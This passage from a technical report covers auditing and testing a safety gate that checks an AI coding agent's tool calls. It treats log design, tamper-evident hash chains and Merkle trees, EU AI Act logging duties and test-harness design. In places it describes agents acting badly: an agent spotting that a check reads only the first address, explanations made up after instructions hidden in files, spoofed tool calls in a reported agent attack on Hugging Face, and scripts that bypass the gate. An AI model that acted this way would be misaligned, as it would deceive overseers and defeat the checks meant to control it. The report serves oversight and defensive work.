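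### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues make these demands measurable. They start from what an auditor must state: which action took place, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part of this statement corresponds to one dimension of auditability, and each dimension has two metrics.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
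|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields present for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
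| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of policies that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with the whole chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered |
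| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a four-level scale from unprotected to digitally signed. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

The measures are paired because a log can score well on an easy measure and still be a poor record. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries has an action coverage rate of 100% and a record fidelity close to zero. A log that shows nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden shows which.

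An agent's run counts as auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet the organisation's thresholds. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how good the audit is or how much work it takes. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on the thresholds and have not yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions. They say their gate, Aegis, records the agent that made a call and its session, but only part of the chain above it.

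Several of the metrics also need information that the log cannot provide. The action coverage rate, for example, requires the total number of relevant actions, including those missing from the log. In a test with scripted actions that number is known, but in live operation it has to come from an independent source, such as the services' own logs.

### When nobody logged the data class

The third dimension rests on a proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against recorded fields. Put simply, a record can settle a policy only if

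**fields the policy requires ⊆ fields the record contains**

where the right-hand side combines the fields from every step that bears on the policy. If one required field is missing from all of these steps, the answer is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. The proof is a single step, because Nian and colleagues define decidability by this inclusion. They concede that the result is not deep. Its value lies in the warning that one omission from the log's design can disable every policy that uses the missing field.

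Take one of their sample policies: no external network call may follow access to a given class of data unless the data have been sanitised. Let the class be customer data, and suppose the log of the coding agent contains these events:

1. At 14:02 the agent reads the file `q3-export.csv`.
2. At 14:05 it runs a conversion script.
3. At 14:06 it uploads the result to an approved external host.

For each event, the log records the tool, the full arguments, the user, the verdict and all the versions, but not the class of data involved. The upload broke the policy if the file contained real customers' details and the script only changed the format, but not if a developer had filled the file with made-up test data. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether the upload broke the policy, and adding more entries of the same design would not help.

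Omitting the data class from the record affects more than this upload. If 12 of an organisation's 40 structural policies depend on the data class, at most 28 remain decidable, a rate of 70%. Record fidelity could still be perfect, because it counts only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's external effect, which may not include the data class, so the two metrics have to be checked separately.

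The proposition is sometimes stricter than an auditor needs. If the log reliably shows that the agent made no external calls that day, an auditor can conclude that it complied with this policy without knowing the data class. A checker that evaluates the rule step by step could return "comply" where the general condition gives "undecidable".

An auditor might try to open the file afterwards, but someone may have changed or deleted it. A stored hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the content, could show whether a surviving copy is the file that the agent read, and the auditor could then classify that copy. Without such a trace, the auditor cannot recover this information. Nian and colleagues report that little can be recovered from an agent system's final text alone. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's output. After they had removed all agent identifiers, it still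 attributed between 21.5% and 24.5% of the output to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods, but it could not check compliance.

An easier remedy before deployment is for the team to list the fields that each policy needs and compare them with the design of the log. In this example, the comparison would show that the log lacks the data class and a field for sanitisation. Someone must also decide where the labels come from, because a policy can still be checked against a wrong label, but the result will be wrong.

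### Explaining, recomputing and rerunning a verdict

Reconstructing a decision can mean three things, each requiring a more detailed record than the last. The simplest is explaining the verdict. For dec-4471, an auditor reads the five stored values, applies the formula and sees that D blocked the call. This requires no software and is usually what a user who disputes a block needs. However, the auditor has to trust that the stored values are correct.

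To test those values, the auditor runs build 118 of the rule layer on the stored inputs and checks that it returns "block" again. Fixed rules must give the same result on the same inputs, so a different result means that the auditor has the wrong software or inputs, or that the record is wrong. The inputs include everything the gate looked up at the time: the approved list at revision 57, the session's permissions, the clock and the mirror's response about the destination. If the rule layer queries the mirror again, the response may have changed, which would make the comparison invalid. The gate therefore has to store the responses it received along with its queries.

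The team can recompute the classifier's result only from the stored score. Since 0.31 is below the threshold of 0.70, F should have been false. If the team kept the scores of all calls, including those far below the threshold, it can also work out what a different threshold would have done.

The most demanding way to reproduce a decision is to rerun the classifier on its stored input. In a gate like Claude Code's auto mode, that input covers much of the session, so the gate has to store far more than the disputed call. Even with identical input, a language model may give a different answer, because its output is usually partly random and small numerical differences between runs can change the result in a close case. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version that made the decision.

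A rerun therefore cannot establish what the classifier did at the time of the original decision. Suppose the record shows F as false, meaning the classifier did not flag the input, but the same version flags the same input in 12 of 20 reruns. The record may still be correct. The reruns show that the call was near the classifier's decision boundary and that the gate would often have treated it differently, which is a reason to add a fixed rule for such calls. If all 20 reruns flagged the input, an auditor should suspect that the stored version or input was not the one originally used.

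Kainan and Hershman similarly point out that an agent can take a different path when given the same request again, so the finished code cannot replace a record of the session. Rerunning the agent may produce a harmless call where it previously proposed a dangerous one.

### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Kainan and Hershman include this text in their session log, and it is worth keeping. If the agent wrote "the approved host is down, so I will use host-b", an investigator can check that claim against the approved host's logs. If it wrote "the check only looks at the first address", the security team learns of a possible flaw in the gate and that the agent had noticed it.

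The model's explanation is itself a model output and may not describe the process that led to the call. The model may have produced a plausible justification for an action that something else prompted, such as an instruction hidden in a file. The explanation is wrong if the approved host was working, but even if that host was down, the outage may not have caused the call. Repeating the task many times with the approved host available would give better evidence. If the agent still chooses host-b, the outage was probably not the reason.

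As Kainan and Hershman explain, a digital signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement, but not whether the statement is true or complete. They also cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The record should therefore keep the agent's text and the calls observed at the gate in separate, clearly labelled fields, so that nobody mistakes the agent's description of a call for the call itself.

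### Privacy, secrets and storage

Full arguments can contain passwords, and the classifier's input can contain everything a user typed in an hour. A complete log is therefore a valuable target, as Surapani and colleagues observe, and it may hold details about people who never used the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also warns of surveillance, since the same log gives an employer a detailed record of what its workers do. The paper recommends limiting the log's permitted uses, tying access to roles, setting retention periods, and being able to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

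Technical measures can reduce the exposure of sensitive data, but each makes decisions harder to reconstruct. *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform for AI systems, adds hashes of the input and output to its records and redacts sensitive content before the data leave the system. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that action records refer to tool outputs by hash, and that any content that must be included be encrypted for a specific auditor. A hash can confirm that a file is the original but cannot recreate a missing one, so if a gate keeps only hashes, auditors can explain its verdict but not recompute it. Plain hashes also protect short or predictable values poorly, because an attacker can hash likely guesses until one matches. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this.

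Redacting the text that triggered a block can prevent an auditor from reproducing the decision. If a rule blocked a call because it contained a password, and the log replaces the password with asterisks, rerunning the rule on the logged call may return "allow". A better replacement records what the rule found, for example "credential, production database, matched pattern 12", so the auditor can follow the decision without seeing the password.

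Storage is the lesser problem. A gate that handles 10,000 calls a day and writes two kilobytes of structured fields for each produces 20 megabytes a day. If the classifier's input averages 100 kilobytes, keeping all of it adds one gigabyte a day. To limit the volume, Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. But a gate's worst errors are the calls it should have blocked and instead judged harmless, so those calls would have the thinnest records. A compromise would be to keep the structured fields for every call, and to keep the full content, for a short period, only for blocked, escalated and overridden calls plus a random sample of the rest.

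Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on audit design, and acknowledge that they have not established which privacy techniques leave a record good enough to audit. The right balance between privacy and auditability will differ between deployments, but an organisation should at least record which kind of reconstruction it has given up, and for which calls.

### Failures of oversight that tool logs miss

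A log can contain every tool call, argument and version and still fail to show that the human part of the system broke down. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes this argument about high-risk uses of AI. Many serious failures, it contends, arise because people misunderstand who is responsible, hand over tasks unclearly, supervise in name only, or fail to repair a misunderstanding. The paper proposes a minimum set of additional records:

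- transfers of authority between people and the system
- the system's declared role and the role that it played in practice
- the points at which a person exercised oversight
- episodes in which someone corrected a misunderstanding
- signals of whether person and system shared an understanding of the task
- the person who owned the final decision

Its examples are an invented hiring process and Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare. They show that such failures occur or could occur, but not how common they are.

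The paper also claims that ordinary logs do not meet the record-keeping requirements in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but this reading is disputable. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the article uses the word "traceability" once without defining it, and that its detailed minimum list applies to only one category of system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers Article 14, on human oversight, a firmer basis, because a log can technically meet the recording requirement without providing useful evidence that anyone could have intervened effectively.

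The engineering argument does not depend on the legal one, and for a gate it mainly concerns P. In Anthropic's experiment with a plainly dangerous command, the testers who let it through would have left the same entry as a careful reviewer, an approval with a name and a time. *Traccia* stores the reviewer's identity and comments with the decision. The record should also contain the exact text the reviewer saw, the time between display and answer, and the number of prompts the person had already answered in the session. If a command fills the screen and is approved after half a second, the timing shows that nobody read it, although a delay of 30 seconds would not prove that someone did.

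*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* observes that sending every action to a person for approval would satisfy the letter of Article 14 on human oversight but defeat its purpose. The log of such a system would show many human decisions, and only the number of prompts and the speed of the answers would reveal the problem.

From the ICML list, a decision record can easily include transfers of authority, points of oversight and the owner of the decision, because software can capture these as events or names. It can capture corrections in part. If a user undoes an action shortly after the gate allowed it, linking the two events identifies a possible missed block. Somebody has to interpret the conversation to judge whether the agent kept to its declared role or shared the user's understanding of the task. The gate cannot record these judgements as facts, so they belong in a periodic review of sampled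 sessions, with the reviewer's name beside each one.

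## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and lawful

Anyone who can edit a gate's log can disguise a missed block as an ordinary permitted call by changing one field. Cryptography makes such changes detectable with little overhead. It is much less effective at revealing calls that were never logged, so those need other checks. EU law also sets a minimum retention period for some AI systems' logs.

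### A chain of hashes

The common hash function SHA-256, written H below, produces fingerprints of 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers the record itself and the hash before it:

**h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)**

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0), and every later hash depends on all the records up to that point.

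Take the administrator who put host-b on the approved list for just long enough to let one call through. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the log could look like this:

| Record | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:10, administrator adds host-b to the approved list | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:11, gate allows a call to host-b | a94b |
| 3 | 10:12, administrator removes host-b from the list | 15d0 |

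Suppose an intruder later changes "host-b" in record 2 to "host-a", which has been on the list for years. An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7c1e for record 1, but H(7c1e, record 2) now gives e260 instead of the stored a94b, which exposes the change. If the intruder has also replaced a94b with e260, the mismatch moves to record 3, because H(e260, record 3) gives 3f87 instead of the stored 15d0.

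The intruder can replace that hash too. H is public and uses no secret, so anyone with write access can recompute the rest of the chain. The altered log is then consistent, and an auditor with only the log will find no fault in it. An auditor who noted 15d0 at 10:13 will see that the log now ends in 3f87. The protection therefore depends on keeping a copy of the latest hash where the intruder cannot reach it, and one such copy covers every earlier record.

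*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service that runs on a different machine from the agent and chains every decision in this way. The service also includes a sequence number in each hash. It uses a fixed encoding for records because even an extra space would change the hash. When the service checks the chain, it reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing sequence number, a wrong link or a changed record.

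### Signatures and Merkle trees

The gate digitally signs each record, or each new hash in the chain, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the log but lacks the private key can no longer produce a valid replacement.

Nian and colleagues' integrity scale ranks signed logs above hash-chained ones. This ranking makes sense for tampering by outsiders, but the organisation that operates the gate often holds the signing key and can sign a rewritten log. In a dispute with that organisation, an unsigned chain whose latest hash is held by a third party is better evidence than a signed chain with no outside copy.

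Long chains are also slow to check, because an auditor verifying an old record against the latest hash has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree shortens this process. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed logs built on Merkle trees in 2009, and Nian and colleagues name that work as the cryptographic foundation of their integrity requirements.

The log first hashes each record. It then hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. For four records with hashes L1 to L4:

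**root = H(H(L1, L2), H(L3, L4))**

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor that record, L4 and H(L1, L2). The auditor computes L3 from the record, hashes it with L4, hashes the result with H(L1, L2), and compares the outcome with the root. This inclusion proof needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, a proof for one record among a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor doesn't need to see the other records, which matters if they contain other users' data.

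An inclusion proof covers one record. A similarly short proof can show that a newer root extends an older one, so an auditor who kept yesterday's root can check that all of yesterday's records are still there and unchanged.

### What a valid chain does not prove

A valid chain does not prove that the gate logged every event. If the gate made 1,500 decisions and recorded only 1,000, those 1,000 records still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents and lists completeness as a non-goal.

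The chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when the gate wrote it. If faulty software records "no matching request in the mirror's log" without checking, the chain preserves the false statement, as it would one written by an intruder who had taken over the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the limit that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in 1999, which is that the log can protect entries made before a break-in, but nobody can trust those made afterwards.

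Finally, someone with the signing key and write access can replace the log from any point onwards without the chain revealing it. *aiAuthZ* has the same limit, since detecting a rewrite of its whole table requires a hash stored elsewhere.

### Finding missing and false entries

**Writing outside the agent's reach.** An agent that writes its own log can omit entries, so another component should write the log and hold the signing key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which a separate component, such as a gateway, should write the records for any agent whose identity an authority has confirmed, and sign them with its own key. Other agents may log their own actions. Like the text by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, the proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body, and is not a standard.

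A company that runs both the agent and the gateway might want some records to disappear, even if the draft is right that a separate component has no incentive to omit or alter them. Sharif's proposal to store every record twice deals with this risk better. The operator keeps a searchable database for daily work, while a compliance team or an outside auditor controls an append-only copy, and the two are compared every hour or day.

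*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system for computing clusters that captures evidence below the agent's software. It observes system calls in the operating-system kernel and sends the evidence to a central verifier with a tamper-evident ledger. This can reveal what a script did after the gate allowed the agent to run it. The system is called AEGIS but is different from the Aegis gate.

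**Recording intent before execution.** A log written only after the action cannot show that the check came first. Entries in an append-only log cannot be completed later, so the gate needs to record the verdict before the action and the outcome afterward in a separate, linked entry. Sharif's draft requires a prior record for every decision to refuse or escalate. For high-risk AI systems, it also requires one before any action that changes external state, moves money or delegates work to another agent.

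The component that writes a record also labels it as written "before" or "after" the action, and an auditor cannot detect a false label from the log alone. A timestamp from an outside authority can show that the record existed by a certain time, and the target service's log shows when the request arrived. But according to the draft, such a timestamp takes roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds, while R1 allows 200 milliseconds for the whole verdict. Batching timestamps reduces the overhead per record, but an action may then run before its record has a timestamp. Independent proof of the order is therefore practical only for selected actions, such as large payments.

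The gate must also block the call if it cannot write the first record. Otherwise an attacker could fill the disk and then act without being recorded. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the planned logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, requires technical documentation to specify how failures are handled, and gives a full log memory as an example.

**Sequence numbers and heartbeats.** If the gate numbers each call on arrival, a log that jumps from 4,472 to 4,474 is missing a record. But deleting the last 50 records shortens the log without leaving a gap. To limit how much can be deleted unnoticed, the gate can write a small record, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, such as every minute, even when no calls arrive. If it is 14:30 and the last heartbeat dates from 14:07, either the gate has stopped or someone has removed the end of the log. A separate monitor has to check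 for missing heartbeats.

As a related safeguard, Sharif's format calls for each session to end with a closing record that includes the number of records in the session, and for monitoring systems to detect sessions that lack one. Neither safeguard reveals a call that bypassed the gate, because such a call never received a number.

**Outside witnesses.** The operator can regularly deposit the latest hash with a third party. *aiAuthZ* suggests cloud storage that prevents overwriting, or a public transparency log (an append-only list anyone can inspect). The operator then cannot rewrite earlier records without contradicting the deposited hash, even with the signing key. Comparing deposits also reveals an operator who shows one history to a regulator and another to a customer.

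Records made since the last deposit can still be altered, so hourly deposits leave up to an hour of records unprotected. An operator who wants time to edit the log may delay the next deposit, so an outside party has to notice when one is late.

**Reconciliation with network logs.** Besides the target services' logs, auditors can compare the gate's records with the log of a firewall that another team runs. Suppose the firewall recorded 1,204 connections from the agent's sandbox in a day, and the gate recorded 1,200 allowed calls that should each have opened one connection. Comparing the totals suggests four unexplained connections. Matching the entries one by one gives a different result:

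| Result of matching | Number | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with a decision record | 1,197 | The call went through the gate |
| Connection without a decision record | 7 | The call bypassed the gate, or its record is missing |
| Decision record without a connection | 3 | The call failed before connecting, or the record is false |

Matching by time alone is unreliable because clocks differ and several calls may run at once. Sharif's draft requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. Matching by the decision's number is better. The gate can attach this number to each request it forwards, provided that the firewall or the target service logs it. Even then, one permitted script may open dozens of connections, and encryption hides what they carried. Deleting a local file leaves no network trace, so the independent source for local actions has to be the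 operating system.

### The Agent Flight Recorder experiment

Bindschaedler and colleagues built several of these techniques into one prototype and measured how much each added. Their recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls and turns each into a structured event, including the policy check and any human approval. It chains the events and groups every 100 of them into an epoch with its own Merkle root M(t). It then links the epochs:

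**R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))**

The recorder publishes R(t) and a link to the preceding epoch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The events themselves stay with the operator, and each can be encrypted with its own key. An auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to those three and check the events against the published value. The published links reveal if an entire epoch is missing, but not if the recorder never received an event.

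To test tamper detection, the researchers attacked a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The rates below are shares of those ten attempts:

| Attack | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, conflicting history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

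There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the last event because, in this design, an event's hash is stored only in its successor. The Merkle layer caught those changes because it stores hashes of all the events in an epoch.

The bottom row is the relevant one for a dishonest key holder. Editing an event and recomputing everything after it creates a conflicting history, which only the published values revealed. The 100% for edits under "With Merkle trees" therefore applies only to an attacker who leaves the stored hashes unchanged. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype implements it correctly.

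The recorder was fast. The full system took about 48 microseconds to record an event at the median, compared with 20.3 for plain logging on the same events, so it added about 27. The paper incorrectly reports the full 48 as added time. The slowest 1% of events took 30 milliseconds or more because closing an epoch included preparing and signing a blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. On 38 events from five real coding-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds to plain logging.

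Publishing more often shortens the period in which someone could alter the log unnoticed, but costs more. The researchers measured the computation needed for 100 transactions and projected prices for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

| Events per epoch | Unprotected period | Ethereum | Cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
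| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These prices depend on assumed fees and exchange rates. The experiment also did not compare the blockchain with cheaper witnesses, such as a timestamp authority, so it does not show that a gate needs a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They reserve the blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral witness in advance.

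The prototype also made incidents easier to investigate. In a test with a planted attack, a keyword search of the plain log for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field in the structured log returned only the correct event. The researchers designed both the attack and the queries. The improvement came from the structure of the records rather than the cryptography.

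### What a signed log costs in a working gate

The recorder's times exclude the gate's own decision. Aegis's median of 8.3 milliseconds per call covers the whole delay, from extracting the arguments to evaluating the policy, including the trip to the gate's server. For the same 1,000 consecutive calls, Nian and colleagues also report a 95th percentile of 14.7 milliseconds and a 99th of 23.1. Aegis chains and signs its records on the same path, but the figures do not separate the time this takes. Sharif's draft estimates that encoding, hashing and signing each record takes about two milliseconds on ordinary hardware.

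Even at the 99th percentile, the delay is about an eighth of the 200 milliseconds in R1. A gate that uses a large language model as its classifier would take much longer, since Nian and colleagues put a typical model response at one to 30 seconds. Signing would add little to that time, so speed is a poor reason to leave the log unprotected.

### Deleting personal data from a chained log

Data protection law may require an organisation to erase personal data, but changing a record breaks the chain of hashes that links the records. In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" replaces the record and keeps its number, time and link to the previous record. The next record's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, and the software that checks the chain accepts the break.

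No later hash covers the tombstone's own text, so someone with write access could replace an inconvenient record with a tombstone and give any reason for the deletion. A separate, chained entry for each deletion, ideally with a second person's approval, would make this harder.

*aiAuthZ* avoids breaking the chain. Its chain covers fingerprints of the contents and the decisions, and the encrypted contents are stored alongside it. The service can delete the contents after the retention period without changing any hash, and it records the deletion as a new entry in the chain. An auditor can still establish that the gate blocked a call at 10:04, but not what the call contained.

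Destroying only the key has a similar effect if nobody can recreate it. The flight recorder derives each event's key from an epoch key, and the epoch key from a master secret. Deleting an event's key therefore achieves nothing while the operator still has the epoch key or the master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can identify someone.

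### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that repairs software tests would not normally fall into either group, but one that ranks job applicants probably would. If a gate is part of a high-risk system, its decision records could supply the required logs.

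Three provisions divide the work:

- **Article 12** covers the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the online text of the provision, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system reaches the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.
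- **Article 19** requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control.

Both retention duties require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that runs the gate on its own servers will usually have to keep the logs as the deployer. With a hosted gate, the provider may hold some or all of the logs, and the contract should specify who keeps which ones.

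For the gate with 10,000 calls a day, six months of structured fields take about 3.7 gigabytes, and keeping the classifier's full input as well would take more than 180 gigabytes. An organisation that wants to delete these inputs after a few weeks to protect privacy must first establish that they are not among the logs the Act requires it to keep.

Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, hashes, signatures, append-only storage or outside witnesses, so a text file that any administrator can edit might satisfy it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection. Other rules, such as the GDPR's duty to secure personal data, may still require some protection. But an organisation should not present a hash chain as an Article 12 requirement, or treat compliance with Article 12 as evidence that nobody altered the log.

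Many guides still state that these duties apply from August 2026. That date is out of date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postponed them. As the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sets out, the obligations for high-risk systems now apply as follows:

- from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
- from 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I

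Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems in service before these dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the position of public authorities is unclear. A team that replaces its gate's classifier in 2028 should therefore check whether the change is significant enough to bring the whole system under the Act.

### The logging standards are still drafts

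The EU postponed the duties partly to allow time for technical standards. Two of these standards cover logging, and neither was final when last confirmed. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), supplies the technical basis, while the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, the last before publication, and the European database StandICT still listed it at that stage in early September.

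The European text is further behind. On 28 May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027. Publication alone would not give it legal effect, because providers that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the Act only once the EU's Official Journal cites it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first standard cited for the AI Act was EN 18286, which concerns quality management. No such citation had yet been reported for a standard covering Article 12.

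The drafts are still useful for planning. For example, prEN 18229-1 defines "traceability", which Article 12 leaves undefined. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Each record of a gate's decisions therefore needs its version fields. For irreversible harm, the draft also requires logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. If stolen personal data surfaced a year after a leak, a company that had deleted the log after six months would not have met this requirement.

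The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 leaves most of the choice about tamper evidence to the organisation, which must identify its own requirements for integrity and confidentiality. It lists integrity checking as something logging can include but does not prescribe a method. A gate's designers must therefore choose for themselves between a chain, signatures and a witness, and can base the choice on who might want to alter the log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes further rules on storage. The organisation must determine who may read, write or delete logs, and third parties may have access only if they can keep them secure.

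The IETF texts have less standing than either draft. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an individual proposal in its second version, dated 19 August 2026, and expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is also a proposal, not an IETF standard. The label "Intended status: Standards Track" at the top of Sharif's text describes the author's aim.

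The legal part of Sharif's draft also contains errors. It places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26(6), and keeps the old date of August 2026. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for life cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one for transparency in general, although both concern logging. The draft's rules on prior records and independent recorders are worth adopting on their technical merits, but a compliance team should take the legal requirements from the Act itself.

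## How the test harness is built

A decision record shows what the gate did with a past call. To find out what a new version of the gate would do, a team needs a test harness, which is software that sets up prepared cases, runs the gate on them, and judges and reports the results. An error in the harness can hide an error in the gate, so the harness needs testing too.

### From the case store to the report

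A test run passes through seven parts of the harness:

1. The case store supplies the cases, each with its own version number.
2. The environment set-up creates the starting state, including files, permissions, the clock and stand-ins for outside services.
3. The harness loads the gate under test, with every version pinned.
4. The runner sends the calls and collects verdicts, response times and side effects.
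5. The test oracle judges whether each result was correct.
6. The comparison sets the results beside those of the last accepted version.
7. The report links the results to requirements and to the versions that produced them.

The harness has to reset its state before each case. Otherwise, an approval from one case may carry over to the next, and the gate may allow a call it should have escalated. The result would then depend on the order of the cases.

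Pinning means fixing the exact version of every item that a decision record lists, from the gate's build to the classifier's prompt and threshold. Changing the model can affect results substantially. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.78 for keeping to the financial documents it had retrieved, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 with the same prompt.

If a case crashes or times out, the runner should report it as "not run" and keep it in the total so that the missing result is not overlooked. In Maiorano's harness, a measure of answer relevance returned no value in any run, and the harness calculated the overall score from the remaining measures. It lists missing measures beside the score, but a reader who looks only at the score will not notice that any are missing.

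The harness should compare the old and new versions case by case. If each passes 392 of 400 cases, the new version may still have fixed five faults and introduced five others, which the totals would hide. Both versions must also be run on the same cases. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs, during which the question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. The success rate fell as the questions became harder, so the drop alone did not show that the assistant had become worse.

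### A stored case for the coding agent

The matrix row for R1 contained a failed test, T3, in which an approved host redirects the mirror to an unapproved one. Before deciding, the gate asks the mirror which hosts a fetch would contact. The stored case could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | T3, version 2 |
| Requirement | R1, version 3 |
| Starting state | Session authenticated; mirror in scope; no approval; only host-a on the approved list; classifier set to "not flagged"; mirror set to report a redirect from host-a to host-b |
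| Event sequence | 1. User asks for a repair to the parser test. 2. Agent proposes `mirror-fetch parser-lib 2.1 --from host-a` |
| Expected verdict | Block within 200 milliseconds, because D is false under R1 |
| Forbidden side effects | Mirror receives the fetch; host-b receives a connection; approved list changes |
| Severity | High: a missed block leads to H1 |
| Origin | Hazard analysis: the gate may check only the first address |

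The expected verdict includes the reason because a gate can block a call for a reason the case wasn't meant to test. If someone misspells host-a when writing the case, the gate will block the call as a request to an unknown host, and the test will pass without exercising the redirect if it checks only that the call was blocked.

Each test case lists the forbidden side effects separately from the verdict, because a call can run despite a "block". It also records the severity, so that the people deciding on a release can judge how much a failure matters. Later maintainers can see why the case exists from its origin, which may be a hazard analysis, an incident or an attack that a tester devised.

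The harness also needs to pair T3 with a harmless test, T1, which fetches from host-a without a redirect. A gate that blocks every fetch would pass T3 but fail T1.

### Four levels of testing

The same requirement can be tested on a single function or on the whole installation:

| Level | What runs | Example of a fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | The destination rule, with inputs from the test | The rule ignores redirects |
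| Classifier alone | The classifier with its real prompt and threshold, on stored inputs | A new version flags fewer password uploads |
| Assembled gate | All the rules, the classifier and the formula, up to the verdict | The formula lacks its brackets |
| Deployed path | The agent's sandbox, the gate, the enforcement point and stand-ins for the services | The gate's block has no effect |

Tests of one rule take milliseconds, so developers can run thousands after every change, and a failure points directly to the faulty code. Tests of the deployed path are slow and give less information about the cause of a failure, but they find faults that tests at all the other levels miss.

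For example, teams often introduce a gate in "log only" mode, which records verdicts without applying them. If someone forgets to switch this mode off, the gate correctly records a "block" verdict for T3, but the fetch still runs. The first three levels pass because none of them includes the enforcement point.

Time limits can cause the same result even when each component works as its developers intended. Suppose the gate answers after 180 milliseconds, within the 200 that R1 allows, but the enforcement point waits only 150 and then forwards the call.

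A bypass leaves even less evidence, because the gate never receives the call and so cannot return a wrong verdict. To test for bypasses, the harness has to try every known route from the sandbox to the mirror, such as a script that contacts the mirror directly. It then has to check the stand-in mirror's log against the decision records and count any request without a matching record as a failure.

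### Breaking the gate's surroundings on purpose

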